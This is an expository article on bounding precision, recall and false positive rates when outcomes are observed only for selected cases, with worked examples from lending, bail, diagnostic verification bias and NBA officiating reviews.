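# Bounding precision, recall and related measures of a decision rule when some outcomes are never observed

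## What precision and recall measure, and which outcomes are missing

Precision and recall are standard measures of how well a yes-or-no rule identifies a target group. A bank may use such a rule to identify loan applicants who would default, a court to identify defendants who would miss a hearing, and a hospital to identify patients who have a disease. Precision is the share of the people the rule picks out who belong to the target group. Recall is the share of the target group that the rule picks out. Calculating either one requires comparing the rule's output with each person's outcome. In these three settings, the outcomes are unknown for a large part of the population, because an earlier decision about whom to fund, release or test also determined whose outcome was observed. Methods for bounding precision and recall combine the recorded outcomes with an explicit assumption about the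 unrecorded ones, and produce a range of values instead of a single number.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome used to train or test a model, and labels are selective when they exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. The paper's main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant, and since judges do not choose at random, the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

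Lending works the same way. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had made, the company could easily check the model's decision against the repayment record. But it had no repayment records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have accepted.

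Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, add the example of medical testing, where a hospital learns whether a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor ordered the test. Testing does not change whether the patient had a heart attack, but a default cannot happen without a loan. For a refused applicant, the "true outcome" therefore means whether they would have defaulted if the lender had made the loan.

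### The measures, and where the unseen people enter them

Let X be everything the lender recorded about a person. Let r(X) = 1 if the rule flags the person, D = 1 if the outcome was observed, and Y\* be the true outcome, with Y\* = 1 for the outcome the rule looks for. The people with Y\* = 1 are called the positive class, which in lending means the people who would default. Data files usually hold the product D × Y\*, so a refused applicant has a zero in the outcome column. Reading that zero as "repaid" is a mistake, because the applicant never received a loan.

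In this notation the three main measures are

$$\text{precision} = P(Y^*=1 \mid r(X)=1) = \frac{P(r(X)=1,\ Y^*=1)}{P(r(X)=1)}$$

$$\text{recall} = P(r(X)=1 \mid Y^*=1) = \frac{P(r(X)=1,\ Y^*=1)}{P(Y^*=1)}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = P(r(X)=1 \mid Y^*=0) = \frac{P(r(X)=1,\ Y^*=0)}{P(Y^*=0)}$$

Recall, also known as the true positive rate or (in medicine) sensitivity, belongs to a wider family that Rambachan and colleagues call positive-class performance. Take any function β₀(X) of the rule's output and average it over the positive class:

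$$E[\beta_0(X) \mid Y^*=1] = \frac{E[\beta_0(X)\,Y^*]}{E[Y^*]}$$

Setting β₀(X) = r(X) gives recall. Setting β₀(X) to a risk score between 0 and 1 gives the average score among people who would default, which is useful when a lender has a score but no fixed cut-off.

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of flagged applicants who would default. The lender can't count all of them because it doesn't observe outcomes for applicants it didn't fund. Precision divides this numerator by the number of flagged applicants, which the lender knows exactly because it can run the rule on every application it received, funded or not. Recall divides it by the number of applicants who would default, which the lender also can't fully count.

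Suppose one more of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If the rule flags that applicant, precision and recall both rise. If it does not, precision stays the same and recall falls. Someone auditing precision therefore needs assumptions only about the refused applicants whom the rule flags, while someone auditing recall needs assumptions about all of them. The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the rule flags, so, as with recall, the unseen outcomes affect both its numerator and its denominator.

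### A lender with two groups of applicants

For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and wants to audit a rule that flags likely defaulters.

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: defaults | Group B: applicants | Group B: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, funded | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Unflagged, funded | 500 | 25 | 500 | 25 |
| Flagged, not funded | 200 | unknown | 100 | unknown |
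| Unflagged, not funded | 200 | unknown | 300 | unknown |

An audit of only the funded applicants gives the same results for each group. In each group, 20 of the 100 flagged borrowers defaulted, so precision is 0.20. A total of 45 borrowers defaulted in each group, including those 20, so recall is 20/45, or 0.444.

Now suppose that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as funded applicants with the same flag status, which is 20% for flagged applicants and 5% for unflagged ones. Group A has 300 flagged applicants, of whom 60 would default, and 700 unflagged applicants, of whom 35 would. Its recall is 60/95, or 0.632. Group B has 200 flagged applicants, of whom 40 would default, and 800 unflagged applicants, of whom 40 would. Its recall is 40/80, or 0.50.

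| | Funded only (A and B alike) | Same rates among unfunded: A | Same rates among unfunded: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.444 | 0.632 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.144 | 0.265 | 0.174 |
| Default rate | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.080 |

The audit of funded applicants missed gaps between the groups of 13 points in recall and 9 points in the false positive rate, because the lender's funding decisions skewed its records more in group A than in group B. In group A, the lender funded a third of flagged applicants and five-sevenths of unflagged ones, so flagged defaulters are underrepresented in its records and recall computed from those records is too low. In group B, it funded half of flagged applicants and five-eighths of unflagged ones. These rates are much closer, so recall is understated by less.

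Among funded defaulters in each group, the odds of having been flagged are 20 to 25. If a group's flagged and unflagged applicants would each default at the same rate whether funded or refused, we can extend these odds to include refused applicants by multiplying them by the funded share of the unflagged and dividing by the funded share of the flagged. This multiplies the odds by 2.14 in group A, giving 60 to 35, and by 1.25 in group B, giving 40 to 40.

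Medical screening usually produces the opposite error, because doctors follow up the patients whom the first test picked out. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical programme that scans 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among biopsied patients alone, recall is 50/55, or 91%. Applying their disease rates to the unbiopsied patients with the same scan result lowers recall to 57%, while precision stays at 50/75. The corrected recall is sensitive to small changes in the number of missed cancers found, because each one counts as ten people. If the biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, corrected recall would be 77%, and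 if they had found one, it would be 87%.

### Complete cases, missing at random and unobserved confounding

Three ways of handling the unseen outcomes have come up so far or are about to, and people often run them together.

A complete-case analysis drops everyone whose outcome is missing and computes the measure on the rest, as the funded-only audit did. In credit scoring this is called the "known good-bad" approach, and Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that it can be highly misleading, especially for comparisons between groups. The result is correct for funded applicants, but it carries over to all applicants only under special conditions. For precision, the lender must have funded flagged people who would default at the same rate as flagged people who would repay. For recall, it must have funded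 flagged defaulters at the same rate as unflagged defaulters. A lender that assesses risk in any way tries to fund people who will repay and turn down those who will default, which works against both conditions.

Complete cases fail when the rule under audit is the funding decision itself. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that zero disparity among accepted people does not imply zero disparity in the population. One common criterion is that creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of a loan. The disparity on this criterion is always zero among accepted people, because they all got a loan.

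Missing at random is an assumption about the people whom a complete-case analysis drops. It holds that, among people with the same X, the outcome has nothing to do with whether anybody observed it:

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X=x,\ D=0) = P(Y^*=1 \mid X=x,\ D=1)$$

Other literatures call this assumption selection on observables, unconfoundedness or conditional ignorability. It allows the lender to be as selective as it likes, provided that everything it acted on is in X or has no bearing on default. Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that the recorded data cannot test the assumption directly. The outcomes that would refute it are the missing ones. The assumption also has to be paired with a second condition, that every kind of applicant had some chance of funding, because otherwise some kinds would have no observed default rate to carry over. The data can partly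 test this second condition.

The second table above uses this assumption with flag and group as the only recorded variables. Recording more variables can change the estimated precision even if the counts stay the same. Suppose the lender also kept a credit score, and that group A's 300 flagged applicants divide evenly into a middling band and a poor band. The lender funded 90 of the 150 in the middling band, of whom 15 defaulted, and 10 of the 150 in the poor band, of whom 5 defaulted. The totals are still 100 loans and 20 defaults. But applying each band's default rate to its refused applicants gives a total of 25 defaulters in the middling band and 75 in the poor band, which raises the estimated precision from 0.20 to 0.33. An assumption that outcomes are missing at random therefore needs to specify which variables it conditions on.

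Unobserved confounding is the failure of that assumption: something outside X affected both the decision and the outcome. A loan officer notices evasive answers in an interview and refuses. An applicant who has been offered a loan knows that a job is about to end and declines it, or accepts because of it. Rambachan and colleagues measure the resulting departure, for people with record x, by

$$\delta(x) = P(Y^*=1 \mid D=0,\ X=x) - P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1,\ X=x)$$

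If δ(x) is zero everywhere, the outcomes are missing at random. If loan officers are good at spotting trouble that the file does not show, δ(x) is positive, and refused applicants would have defaulted more often than funded applicants with the same file. Analysts who allow for confounding can set limits on δ(x) without knowing it, which gives a range of possible values for the measure. The width of those limits must be argued for each lender or court.

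Collecting more data of the same kind does not shrink that range to a point. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a simple example in which everyone has the same X, a quarter of the population has a recorded outcome, and half of the recorded outcomes are ones. A rule that predicts 0 for everyone and a rule that predicts 1 for everyone are each wrong on half of the records. If all the hidden outcomes are zeros, the first rule is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all ones, the two figures swap. A million more records from the same process would also be half ones, so they would not help rank the two rules.

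### Who bears the errors, and why gaps between groups matter

When a lender refuses flagged applicants, a false positive is an applicant who would have repaid and does not get the loan. A false negative is a borrower who gets the loan and defaults, and most of that cost falls on the lender. D'Amour notes that the lender sees defaults but does not see which refused applicants would have repaid. A lender that counts only the mistakes it can see is therefore mostly counting its own losses. In medicine, where a flag leads to a test or treatment, a false negative instead harms the patient, whose illness goes untreated, and a false positive may mean a needless biopsy.

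Differences between groups in these error rates lead to differences in treatment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studies a sentencing policy that gives a maximum penalty to people rated high risk and a minimum penalty to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. Her data come from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated Black defendants there who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend.

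*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the usual fairness criteria for such gaps. Equalized odds requires the rule's output to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no rule, this means that the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equality of opportunity requires this independence only among people with the good outcome, so those who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to.

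Hardt and colleagues write Y = 1 for the good outcome, such as repaying, whereas here Y\* = 1 means default. Their equality of opportunity therefore becomes equality of false positive rates, and equal recall is the other condition in equalized odds. Under the missing-at-random figures, the invented lender meets neither condition. Applicants who would repay are refused more often in group A (0.265 against 0.174), and applicants who would default are approved more often in group B.

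Equal precision does not protect against this. Chouldechova shows that the measures obey an identity, where p is the share of a group in the positive class:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{recall}$$

If two groups have equal precision but different p, their recall and false positive rates cannot both be equal. In the lender's case, precision is 0.20 in both groups while p is 0.095 in A and 0.080 in B, so the groups must differ in recall, false positive rate or both. The funded-only audit could find all three measures equal because the default rate among funded applicants happened to be 7.5% in both groups.

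A lender that corrects its rule using funded applicants can therefore build a gap between groups into the rule. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, simulated 100,000 loan applicants in two groups of equal size, one with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. They set a separate cut-off for each group so that, among approved loans, creditworthy people in both groups had the same chance of passing. At every setting they tried, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group was higher than the one they obtained from the full data. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness hurts the group that the earlier decisions screened more harshly. Members of that group who passed a harsh screen have unusually strong files, so a cut-off fitted to them is too strict for the rest of the group.

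The distortion can also be small. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a bail algorithm on New York City cases. They estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who differed in leniency and extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The same calculation on released defendants alone gave a figure 1.2 points lower, and they conclude that selection did little harm in this case.

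Most of the estimated racial gap was in recall. Among defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested if released, the algorithm recommended detention for an estimated 35% or so of white defendants and about 51% of Black defendants. The gap among defendants who would have done neither was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the algorithm might have passed an audit that checked only equality of opportunity.

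## Calculating the bounds from counts

Arnold and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because New York's judges differed in how readily they released people. A lender may have no such variation, but it can still count the applicants whose outcomes it lacks and calculate how much those outcomes could change each measure.

For a yes-or-no rule, only two numbers are unknown. Let u be the number of unfunded flagged applicants who would have defaulted, and v the number of unfunded unflagged applicants who would have defaulted. In group A, the lender saw 20 defaults among flagged borrowers and 25 among unflagged ones, and the rule flags 300 applicants in all, so

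$$\text{precision} = \frac{20+u}{300} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{20+u}{45+u+v}$$

Each choice of u and v gives one value of precision and one of recall. The bounds on each measure are its smallest and largest values over all the choices the lender allows.

### The worst case

With no assumptions, u can be anything from 0 to 200, because group A has 200 unfunded flagged applicants. The range for v is also 0 to 200. Precision is lowest, at 20/300 or 0.067, if none of the unfunded flagged applicants would have defaulted, and highest, at 220/300 or 0.733, if all of them would have.

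Recall is lowest if no unfunded flagged applicant would have defaulted (u = 0) and every unfunded unflagged applicant would have (v = 200), which gives 20/245, or 0.082. It is highest in the reverse case (u = 200 and v = 0), which gives 220/245, or 0.898. The denominators match only because group A has 200 unfunded flagged applicants and 200 unfunded unflagged ones. Group B has 100 unfunded flagged applicants and 300 unfunded unflagged ones, and its recall lies between 20/345 (0.058) and 120/145 (0.828).

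Economists call these worst-case bounds and associate them with Charles Manski, who began publishing on them in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had already used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the results were often very conservative.

As in Mansouri's example, more records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges. We can see what fixes the width by splitting precision into a part that the lender observes and a part that it does not:

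$$P(Y^*=1 \mid r=1) = \underbrace{P(Y^*=1 \mid r=1, D=1)}_{0.20}\,\underbrace{P(D=1 \mid r=1)}_{1/3} + \underbrace{P(Y^*=1 \mid r=1, D=0)}_{\text{between 0 and 1}}\,\underbrace{P(D=0 \mid r=1)}_{2/3}$$

A larger sample estimates the three known numbers more accurately but gives no information about the fourth. The width of the range is therefore the share of flagged applicants whose outcomes are unobserved, which is two thirds in group A and one half in group B.

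The same arithmetic works for outcomes with more than two values. For a rating from 1 to M, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width of the worst-case range for the average rating as (M − 1) times the share of ratings that are missing. If a quarter of the ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the range is one point wide. These bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower range is valid without a further assumption.

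The range for recall is harder to predict from the share of missing outcomes, because recall's denominator is the number of people who would default, which can be small. Suppose the lender had seen the same 45 defaults, 20 of them flagged, and was missing outcomes for only 40 unflagged applicants out of 1,000. Recall could then be anywhere from 20/85 to 20/45, or 0.235 to 0.444. The range is wide even though only 4% of the outcomes are missing, because those 40 applicants could nearly double the number of defaulters.

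Many practitioners find worst-case bounds too wide to use. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) calculate the optimistic value by filling in every missing label as the classifier predicted it, and the pessimistic value by filling in the opposite. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels removed at random, they judged the results "too loose to be of use to a practitioner". They prefer to give each missing label a probability and report the resulting distribution of the measure. This gives a much more usable answer, but the probabilities depend on assumptions about the missing labels.

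The worst case is still a good place to start. It is easy to compute, and it can rule out some claims, such as that the rule's precision in group A is 0.75. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues for weak assumptions because people who disagree about stronger ones can often accept the conclusions. An analyst who starts from the worst case can also see how each added assumption changes the range.

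### Adding a limit on the unseen default rate

Suppose the lender assumes that, within each cell (a combination of group and flag status), unfunded applicants would have defaulted at between 1 and 2 times the rate of funded applicants. Rambachan and colleagues call limits of this form nonparametric outcome bounds. The next section discusses how to defend particular multiples.

In group A, 20 of the 100 funded flagged applicants defaulted, a rate of 20%. The limit puts the rate among the 200 unfunded flagged applicants between 20% and 40%, so u lies between 40 and 80. Among funded unflagged applicants the rate was 25/500, or 5%, so the rate among the 200 unfunded ones lies between 5% and 10%, and v lies between 10 and 20. Then:

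- The lowest precision is (20 + 40)/300 = 0.20 and the highest is (20 + 80)/300 = 0.333.
- The lowest recall takes u = 40 and v = 20, which gives 60/(45 + 60) = 60/105 = 0.571.
- The highest recall takes u = 80 and v = 10, which gives 100/(45 + 90) = 100/135 = 0.741.

Group B has the same funded rates but 100 unfunded flagged applicants and 300 unfunded unflagged ones, so u lies between 20 and 40, and v between 15 and 30. With 200 flagged applicants, its precision lies between 40/200 = 0.20 and 60/200 = 0.30. Its recall lies between 40/(45 + 50) = 0.421 and 60/(45 + 55) = 0.60.

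The false positive rate depends on the same two unknowns. In Group A, 80 + (200 − u) flagged applicants and 475 + (200 − v) unflagged applicants would repay, and the rate is the first number divided by the sum of both.

| | A: no assumption | A: 1 to 2 times | B: no assumption | B: 1 to 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen flagged defaulters (u) | 0 to 200 | 40 to 80 | 0 to 100 | 20 to 40 |
| Unseen unflagged defaulters (v) | 0 to 200 | 10 to 20 | 0 to 300 | 15 to 30 |
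| Precision | 0.067 to 0.733 | 0.20 to 0.333 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.082 to 0.898 | 0.571 to 0.741 | 0.058 to 0.828 | 0.421 to 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.106 to 0.371 | 0.231 to 0.268 | 0.094 to 0.275 | 0.156 to 0.177 |

The two groups' recall ranges overlap, but that isn't enough to show that their recalls could be equal. Testing for a gap requires bounding the difference itself.

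The funded-only recall of 0.444 and false positive rate of 0.144 both lie outside group A's ranges under the limit. They cannot both be right for group A's 1,000 applicants under any assumption. The rule flags 300 of those applicants, and the two rates would produce 300 flags only if about 519 applicants would default. At most 445 could default, counting the 45 known defaulters and all 400 unfunded applicants.

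### The rule for a yes-or-no decision

The calculation above paired the high count of unseen flagged defaulters with the low count of unseen unflagged ones to get the highest recall. To see why this is always correct, write a for all flagged applicants who would default, seen and unseen, and b for all unflagged applicants who would default. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

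This rises when a rises and falls when b rises, whatever the other number is. So if u and v can vary separately, the highest recall takes the largest u with the smallest v, and the lowest recall takes the smallest u with the largest v. With s₁ and s₀ for the defaults that the lender saw among flagged and unflagged borrowers, and with a bar above or below a letter for its highest and lowest allowed value,

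$$\frac{s_1+\underline{u}}{s_1+\underline{u}+s_0+\overline{v}} \;\le\; \text{recall} \;\le\; \frac{s_1+\overline{u}}{s_1+\overline{u}+s_0+\underline{v}}$$

Both bounds are attainable, because each corresponds to a set of outcomes that fits the records and the limit. Every value between them is also attainable, at least in a population large enough that we can ignore the fact that counts must be whole numbers.

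The lender may record much more than a flag, and may want limits that depend on the whole record X. The rule survives this. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, split the population into cells by the rule's output, the earlier decision and the true outcome. They show that limits on the unseen rate for each kind of person can be added up into one lower and one upper limit for each cell. For the nonparametric outcome bounds, the largest u is

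$$\overline{u} = \sum_{\text{unfunded, flagged}} \min\{1,\ \overline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x)\}$$

where μ₁(x) is the default rate among funded applicants with record x and the upper Γ is the highest multiple the lender allows. The minimum is there because a rate can't exceed 1. The smallest u uses the lower Γ, and the two limits for v are the same sums over unflagged applicants.

The choice of X can matter as much as the choice of multiples. In the earlier credit score example, 15 of 90 funded applicants defaulted in the middling band and 5 of 10 in the poor band, with 60 and 140 applicants left unfunded. Applying the multiples 1 to 2 within each band gives 10 to 20 unseen defaulters in the middling band and 70 to 140 in the poor band. So u is between 80 and 160, and precision is between 100/300 and 180/300, or 0.333 and 0.60. Without the credit score, the same multiples gave 0.20 to 0.333. A range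 of "1 to 2 times the funded rate" therefore means little unless the lender says which funded applicants it is comparing with. The worst-case bounds, by contrast, are the same however many variables the lender records.

The rule also allows the multiple to differ between cells. At the upper end of recall, unfunded flagged applicants default at twice the funded rate, while unfunded unflagged applicants default at the funded rate. If the lender believed that a single multiple between 1 and 2 applied to everyone, group A's recall would range only from 60/95 to 100/145, or 0.632 to 0.690. A single multiple is a much stronger assumption, because it means that loan officers' private information was equally useful for both kinds of applicant.

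The shared unknowns also rule out some combinations of precision and recall, even when each value is within its own range. If precision is 0.333, then u = 80 and recall is at least 100/145, or 0.690. If precision is 0.20, then u = 40 and recall is at most 60/95, or 0.632. A report that pairs the lowest precision with the highest recall therefore describes an impossible case.

### Graded scores

Many lenders use a score instead of a flag. The matching measure is the average score among people who would default, which is the positive-class performance defined earlier with β₀(X) equal to the score. Suppose the score takes three values and the lender's records and limits together give these ranges for the number of people who would default, including defaults it has already seen:

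| Score | Fewest defaulters | Most defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 15 |

With n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the actual numbers, the average score is

$$\frac{0.8\,n_1+0.5\,n_2+0.2\,n_3}{n_1+n_2+n_3}$$

Finding the largest or smallest value of this ratio within the limits is a linear-fractional program, an optimisation of one linear function divided by another. The highest average clearly includes 60 people at 0.8 and 5 at 0.2, but how many to include at 0.5 is less obvious.

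Adding a defaulter with score 0.5 moves the defaulters' average score towards 0.5, so it raises the average only if the average is below 0.5. For the upper bound, we take 60 defaulters at 0.8 and 5 at 0.2. Their average is already above 0.5, so we keep the number of defaulters at 0.5 to its minimum of 10, which gives (48 + 5 + 1)/75 = 54/75 = 0.72. For the lower bound, we take 20 defaulters at 0.8 and 15 at 0.2. With 10 at 0.5, the average is 24/45, or 0.533. This is above 0.5, so adding the other 20 lowers the average to (16 + 15 + 3)/65 = 34/65 = 0.523.

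In general, at the upper bound λ, every unseen rate takes its highest allowed value where the score is above λ and its lowest where the score is below λ. The same rule gives the lower bound if λ stands for that bound and the highest and lowest values are swapped. Where the score equals λ, the unseen rate doesn't affect the result. The rule uses λ to find λ, but there are few possibilities to check. We can sort the unseen rates by score, raise them to their highest allowed values one at a time in that order, and keep the best result.

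| Scores at their highest number | Average, starting from the top score | Average, starting from the bottom score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| One | **0.72** | 0.533 |
| Two | 0.674 | **0.523** |
| All three | 0.629 | 0.629 |

There is also an equation for λ. The differences between a set of numbers and their average sum to zero, so λ must satisfy

$$\sum_j (s_j-\lambda)\,L_j + \sum_j \max\{s_j-\lambda,\,0\}\,(H_j-L_j) = 0$$

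where s_j is a score and L_j and H_j are the fewest and most defaulters with that score. For λ = 0.72, the first sum is 0.08 × 20 − 0.22 × 10 − 0.52 × 5 = −3.2, and the second is 0.08 × 40 = 3.2. The left side falls steadily as λ rises, so there is exactly one solution, and a computer can find it quickly even with thousands of different scores.

Rambachan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for records of any kind. Let π₀(x) be the chance that an applicant with record x was not funded, and recall that δ(x) is the gap between the unfunded and funded default rates. The upper bound on positive-class performance is

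$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{E\big[\beta_0(X)\,\{\mu_1(X)+\pi_0(X)\,\delta(X)\}\big]}{E\big[\mu_1(X)+\pi_0(X)\,\delta(X)\big]}$$

over every δ within the lender's limits. The expression in braces is the overall default rate at X, with funded and unfunded applicants combined. They show that the best δ sits at its upper limit where β₀(x) exceeds the optimum and at its lower limit elsewhere. A yes-or-no rule is the case where β₀ is either 1 or 0. Its recall lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless all the defaulters fall on one side, so the flagged applicants are always above λ and the unflagged ones always below it. That brings back the rule for recall in the previous subsection.

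Precision never needs this treatment, because its denominator is known. It is one of the measures that Rambachan and colleagues call overall performance, which have the form E[β₀(X) + β₁(X)Y\*]. The upper bound on such a measure uses the highest possible unseen rate wherever β₁ is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative. For precision, β₁ is never negative, so the highest rates give the upper bound. For the mean squared error of a score s, β₁ is 1 − 2s, so the largest possible error comes from high default rates among people who scored below 0.5 and low rates among people who scored above 0.5.

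The threshold rule breaks down if the lender adds a constraint that ties the cells together, such as a cap on the total number of defaulters. A linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear limits, can handle such constraints, and standard software solves these programs even when they are very large. The obstacle is the ratio, and a change of variables due to Charnes and Cooper (1962) removes it. Let t be one divided by the total number of defaulters, and let w_j = t × n_j, which is the share of all defaulters who have score s_j. The problem becomes

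$$\max_{w,\,t}\ \sum_j s_j w_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_j = 1,\quad L_j\,t \le w_j \le H_j\,t,\quad t \ge 0$$

The problem is now linear in w and t. In the example, the solution is t = 1/75 and w = (0.8, 0.133, 0.067), which gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.067 = 0.72. Dividing each share in w by t recovers the numbers 60, 10 and 5.

Suppose the lender knows from an outside source that at most 70 of these applicants would default. In the new variables, this is the linear constraint 70t ≥ 1. The solution then has 55 defaulters at 0.8, which is neither the fewest nor the most possible, and the upper bound falls to 50/70, or 0.714.

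### Verification bias and reviewed calls

Medical researchers reached the same formulas while working on a different problem. They call a diagnosis verified when a definitive test, such as a biopsy, has settled it, and they call the distortion in Cronin and Vickers's cancer scans verification bias. Most corrections for this bias assume that the diagnoses are missing at random, given the result of the test being evaluated.

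Kosinski and Barnhart dropped that assumption in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003). They calculate the sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) for every possible number of diseased patients among the unverified, and plot all the pairs. They call the result the test ignorance region. Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) gives their formula for sensitivity, which is the same as the formula for recall above, with u and v as the numbers of unverified diseased patients who tested positive and negative, respectively.

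Alonzo applies the method to 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion. Doctors confirmed or ruled out coronary artery disease in only 78 of them.

| | Positive scan | Negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Disease confirmed | 43 | 15 |
| Disease ruled out | 7 | 13 |
| Not verified | 30 | 379 |

Among verified patients, sensitivity is 43/58, or 74%, and specificity is 13/20, or 65%. With no assumption about the other 409, sensitivity can be anywhere from 43/437 to 73/88 (10% to 83%), and specificity anywhere from 13/50 to 392/399 (26% to 98%). Each verified-patient figure lies inside its range, but Alonzo points out that the pair lies outside the region of possible pairs. If sensitivity were 74%, at most about 10 of the 379 unverified patients with negative scans could have the disease, and specificity would then have to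 be at least 91%. The worst-case calculation is therefore enough to reject the complete-case analysis, even though the range it gives for each measure alone is very wide.

The bounds are more useful when every positive has been checked. Then u is zero, precision is known exactly, and the only unknown is how many cases the test missed. In an invented example from Alonzo, 1,000 people take a screening test with a true sensitivity of 80%. Researchers verify all 170 positives and a tenth of the negatives, and find 80 diseased people among the positives and 2 among the verified negatives. The sensitivity among verified people, 80/82 or 98%, is a poor estimate but a valid upper bound, because any further cases among the unverified negatives could only lower it.

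Professional basketball refereeing is a real example with human decisions. After close games, the National Basketball Association publishes a review of the officiating in the last two minutes and any overtime. The reviewers grade every foul call as correct or incorrect, but they list non-calls only when they consider them material. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, used the reports on 223 games from the 2015–16 season to ask what share of fouls the referees caught.

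A call corresponds to a flag in the lender example, and the positives are the contacts that the league's reviewers graded as fouls or would have if they had looked. The reports list 591 correct calls, 47 incorrect calls and 170 missed fouls. The reviewers graded every call, so precision is 591/638, or 0.926. Recall is at most 591/(591 + 170) = 0.777, because any missed fouls left out of the reports would increase the denominator. Resampling the games gives an interval of 0.744 to 0.806 for this upper bound. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for unlisted fouls.

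The bound depends on the reports including every call, which Guan and Zhou checked against the official play-by-play record. All 1,021 non-technical fouls that the record shows for the reviewed minutes appear in the reports. They note that their result is a special case of the upper bound that Kosinski and Barnhart derived for tests where every positive is verified.

The lower bound is of no practical use. During the reviewed minutes there were more than 24,000 occasions on which an attacker and a defender came close together, and the referees let nearly all of them pass. If every one of those had been a foul, recall would be 0.024. To say anything useful about how low recall might be, we need an assumption about how thorough the reviewers were. If they listed a fraction κ of the missed fouls, then

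$$\text{recall} = \frac{591}{591+170/\kappa}$$

which is 0.736 if they listed 80% of them, 0.676 if they listed 60%, and 0.511 if they listed 30%. An analyst who is confident that the reviewers listed at least 60% can therefore put recall between 0.676 and 0.777. Nothing in the reports shows whether that confidence is justified. Guan and Zhou suspect that some missed fouls go unlisted, because the reviewers leave out plays that they judge immaterial whether or not there was a foul.

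## Choosing an assumption about the unseen outcomes

The lender's range for recall in group A was 0.571 to 0.741 because it assumed that unfunded applicants would default at 1 to 2 times the funded rate. If it had assumed 1 to 3 times, the range would have been 0.522 to 0.800. The records are the same under either assumption, so the lender has to justify its upper limit with other information. This could be what it knows about the people it refuses, another outcome that it observes for everyone, how it assigns applications to loan officers, or how those officers decide.

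### A common form for the assumptions

Rambachan and colleagues express each of these arguments as limits on the confounding function δ(x), the default rate among unfunded applicants with record x minus the rate among funded applicants with the same record:

$$\underline{\delta}(x) \le \delta(x) \le \overline{\delta}(x)$$

The default rate among all applicants with record x is μ₁(x) + π₀(x)δ(x), where μ₁(x) is the default rate of funded applicants, π₀(x) is the unfunded share, and δ(x) is the default rate unfunded applicants would have had minus μ₁(x). In group A, the lender funded 100 of the 300 flagged applicants and 20 of those 100 defaulted, so μ₁ is 0.20 and π₀ is 2/3.

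| Assumption | Limits on δ | Unseen default rate | Rate among all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 0 to 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 times the funded rate | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.333 |
| 0.5 to 2 times the funded rate | −0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.133 to 0.333 |
| Worst case | −0.20 to 0.80 | 0 to 1 | 0.067 to 0.733 |

The two extremes are missing at random, which fixes δ at zero, and the worst case, which allows any δ that keeps the unseen rate between 0 and 1. The limits on δ don't have to include zero. For example, a lender that is certain its officers' judgment adds information beyond the file could set the lower limit at 0.05.

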